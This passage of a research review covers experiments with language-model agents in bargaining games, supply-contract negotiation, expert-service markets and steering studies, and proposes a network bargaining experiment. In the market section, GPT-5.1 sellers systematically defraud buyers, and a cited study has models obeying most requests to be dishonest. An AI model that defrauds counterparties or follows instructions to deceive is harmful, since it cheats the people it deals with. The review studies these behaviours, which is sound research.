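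In the medium version of the game, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible joint gain and groups of models 62 percent. The models proposed trades that left much of the gain to their partners, who usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. Qian and colleagues also wrote a program that calculated which proposal would bring it the highest expected gain. It asked for much more and was often refused, but its groups still reached 74 to 80 percent.

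The models seem to have made little use of the proposer's advantage. People and models never played each other, so it is unclear how well such concessions would work against a tougher bargainer.

### Bargaining over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The pairs reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time but took three rounds on average, whereas two perfectly rational bargainers would need little more than one.

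When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. With one Qwen version, the buyer got 91 percent. Because the same model played both sides, a ruthless buyer explains at most part of this result, and the seller must have given in easily. Qwen's strongest model also did badly as a seller against other developers' models, keeping only 27 percent. The buyer got 91 percent even though neither side had another partner, so a very unequal split does not by itself show structural power.

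A weak actor that nearly always agrees gives up the little protection it could get by refusing. In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the most capable models never did.

Liang and Xu also varied a real source of bargaining power, which was how patient each side was. A patient bargainer loses less by waiting and so depends less on an immediate deal. In the standard theory of alternating offers, where both sides know everything, the side that proposes first gets

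share = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the discount factors of the first and second proposer. If both are 0.9, the first proposer gets 12.6 of 24 points. If the second proposer's falls to 0.8, the first proposer gets 17.1.

The prompts told both models how patient each side was supposed to be. These numbers accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design explained. Models can therefore respond strongly to a difference in power that the prompt states, but this doesn't show whether they would discover one that arises only from the pattern of links. A company can choose what level of patience to put in its agent's prompt, regardless of how much it would actually lose from delay. Liang and Xu found that the best level depended on the role and the model, so claiming the greatest possible patience may not always be the best choice.

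In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which Liang and Xu describe, Claude agents traded employees' personal belongings without human involvement. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. This advantage came from the model rather than from its position. It may hold only within one developer's models, since Liang and Xu found that Qwen's strongest model sold badly despite its ability.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

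Car owners usually can't tell whether a mechanic has replaced the right part, or any part. Erlei and Meub (2026) built markets like this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers. Half of the buyers' problems were big and half were small. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved both kinds, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6. Sellers could apply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

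When the game lasted one round, sellers always planned to cheat buyers, whether the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff or gave them no objective. This earned them nothing, even though it looks like full use of their advantage. Sellers given no objective charged 8 on average for the expensive treatment. At that price, a buyer who expected to be cheated could expect 0.5 × 10 − 8, or −3, and no buyer came. A payoff-maximizing seller would have charged 3, because a cheated buyer would still expect 2, more than from staying away, and the seller would earn 1.

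Over 16 rounds, competition brought prices down and nearly all buyers entered the market, but the cheating continued. The table gives total income for each side of the market.

| Sellers' objective | Buyers can recognize sellers | Sellers' income | Buyers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | No | 84 | 160 |
| Own payoff | Yes | 100 | 55 |
| None given | No | 131 | 103 |
| None given | Yes | 138 | 184 |
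| Joint payoff | Either | −60 | 405 |

Buyers would have earned 102 by staying away throughout. When sellers pursued their own payoff, buyers who could recognize the sellers earned much less, because they looked at the price and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. If buyers don't punish cheating, even a patient seller has no strategic reason to be honest.

Buyers could choose among several sellers, which lowered prices but did not make sellers honest. Alternatives protect a buyer only against what the buyer can observe. In Erlei and Meub's comparison with an earlier experiment on people, the models traded more often and at lower prices, but more of the trade went to a few sellers, and fraud was closer to all or nothing.

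The prompt may have suggested cheating, so the results don't establish that GPT-5.1 cheats by default. The prompt included an instruction to find a strategy and a reminder that sellers had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. In the one-round version, it also included a statement that there would be no future visits.

### What instructions and steering change

Most of the fraud disappeared when the prompt included a sentence stating that these sellers cared only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or only about the total payoff of both. That sentence changed the sellers' behavior more than 16 rounds of experience did.

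But the objective of maximizing total payoff gives a seller no reason to charge enough to cover its costs, because a lower price moves money from seller to buyer and leaves the total the same. That explains how the sellers in the last row of the table could lose 60 while buyers earned 405. If B in the line A–B–C had this objective, it would make sure that a trade took place but would have no reason to prefer either 23 points for itself or an even split.

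A person who uses a model as an agent can also ask it to behave badly. Affonso cites research by Köbis and colleagues in which models complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to be dishonest, compared with 42 percent for human agents. A model buying for a wholesaler may therefore be more likely than a human buyer to follow an instruction to mislead a farmer who has no other customer.

A model's instructions can help the weaker side if that side can read them. Erlei and Meub mention an earlier experiment in which honest human sellers delegated their decisions to a model whose objective buyers could see, and so won business from selfish competitors. B could commit itself to A in the same way, by letting A see the instructions B gives its model.

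Researchers can also change a model's behavior without changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues split the Llama model's internal activity into features and identified the 2,048, or 0.024 percent of the total, that differed most between the generous and the selfish persona. They then kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those from the selfish condition. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they replaced 328 features that are more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning, but by only 1.0 point when they replaced 327 features associated with quick judgments.

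Features associated with words for strategies, such as *split* and *zero*, affected giving, while those associated with words for feelings had little effect. Fair division in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend much on anything like affection for the partner. This may not hold for other models, since Tak and colleagues found that inducing sadness made Qwen3 give more. When they asked Qwen3 in a prompt to act as if it were afraid, it never gambled, whatever the odds. In position B, it would presumably accept any safe offer.

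Steering agents toward generosity may make weak ones more demanding as well as making strong ones kinder. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the model's activity in the generous direction, it offered more in the ultimatum game and also raised the lowest offer it would accept. In the line A–B–C, steering only A this way could leave A worse off, because B would trade with C when A refused.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another 2024 model, in four tasks, including one in which it accepted or refused ultimatum offers. Changing the model's internal activity often worked better than describing a persona, but the advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Fan and colleagues use the ultimatum task to measure altruism, but a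 responder's choices are ambiguous because an altruist may accept 10 of 100 tokens so that the proposer keeps 90, while someone who cares about equality may refuse them.

### Familiar games and the training data

Language models have read a great deal about the ultimatum game. Their answers may therefore reflect what textbooks and articles say about it rather than a general disposition to share. Teo argues that for well-known games a model retrieves the textbook solution instead of working it out. He writes human behavior as that solution plus a correction δ, which stands for the limits of human reasoning:

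human choice = textbook solution + δ

model choice = textbook solution

The second line of argument fits the models that moved toward the theoretical solution as their reasoning improved, but it fits other results badly, including some that Teo himself cites. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people, although the textbook solution is to defect. In the dictator game, the textbook solution is to give nothing, but Llama gave 46.4 percent. If models retrieve their answers, they must also be retrieving reports of what people did, or the common opinion that half is fair.

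This does not answer a broader version of the objection. The Llama model that gave almost half of its money to a stranger sent only 16.4 percent in the trust game, where people send about half. In that game, the money one player sends to another normally grows, and the other can return some of it. A habit of dividing a fixed sum in half explains the two results more simply than a dislike of inequality does, although a model that disliked inequality might also hold back if its partner already had money. B could therefore split the points evenly when the prompt presents a pool of 24, but not when the same choice appears as a list of delivery prices.

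Affonso labeled the choices with neutral letters to make the games harder to recognize, but a model might still recognize a prisoner's dilemma from its well-known payoffs. Teo suggests testing whether a model's choices stay the same when the game is reworded. Qian and colleagues invented a game, so their models could not have memorized its solution. The models still made generous proposals, which suggests that some of their restraint comes from more general training, perhaps training to be agreeable.

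### The missing network experiment

Apparently nobody has yet published an experiment that puts language models in the strong and weak positions of a negatively connected network. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma in networks of about 600 players, taken from an earlier experiment with people. Llama 4, which they chose because it matched the human average best, cooperated in 29 percent of rounds on a regular grid, while people cooperated in 37 percent. Copies of the model also differed less from one another than people did, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points instead of 17. But each player dealt with all its neighbors at once, so nobody could bargain or lose a trade to a rival.

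The line A–B–C would be enough for a first test. A language model plays B, and simple programs play A and C, following the bidding rule from the earlier twelve-round example. A model that always takes the better offer would average 17.5 points. Because the programs raise their offers at a fixed rate, slow bidding by A and C can't be mistaken for the model's restraint, and each better offer the model turns down counts as unused power.

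To find out why a model does not fully exploit its power, researchers would vary whether A can retaliate and whether the prompt identifies the last round. They would also compare prompts that give no objective with prompts that instruct the model to maximize profit. Finally, they would present the same choices both as a textbook bargaining game and in a disguised form, such as a hospital choosing between two laboratories, with costs instead of points.

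| What the model does as B | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Takes the best offer in every condition | It maximizes its payoff |
| Stays with A for less, but only while A can retaliate | Strategic restraint |
| Turns down 23 points in the last round, in both stories | It gives weight to equality or to A |
| Insists on half in the textbook game but takes 23 in disguise | A habit learned from familiar games |

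In a second part, models would play A and C against a program that plays B and always accepts the higher offer. This part is needed because B's share depends on how readily A and C bid, and copies of one model could behave quite differently from two people. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one of two people would accept almost nothing. If A and C are copies of one model drawn from such a population and always respond alike, the chance is only 30 percent, but whenever one would accept almost nothing, so would the other.

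A line of five positions, A–B–C–D–E, would test whether language models can distinguish power from centrality. *A theory on power in networks* (2015) uses such a line to show the difference. C is in the middle and has two possible partners, as do B and D. But B and D can each trade with an end position that has no other partner, so C has to compete with A for B and with E for D, which makes it weak. A model that associates the center with power will ask for too much at C and often go without a trade.

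*Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks* describes a common setup in which participants know only their neighbors and the value of each deal. If models are given only this information, B and C see the same thing at the start, and each can learn its position only from the offers it receives. Showing half of the models the whole network would test whether they can also infer their position from the map.

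People should play the same games as the models, with the same instructions, because earlier human experiments used different pools, numbers of rounds and objectives. If shares vary about as much as in Lewis and Willer's experiment, where the standard deviation was 5 points, about 45 independent sessions per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of 3 points. Using models makes it practical to run many more sessions, but even a thousand runs of one model provide evidence only about that version.
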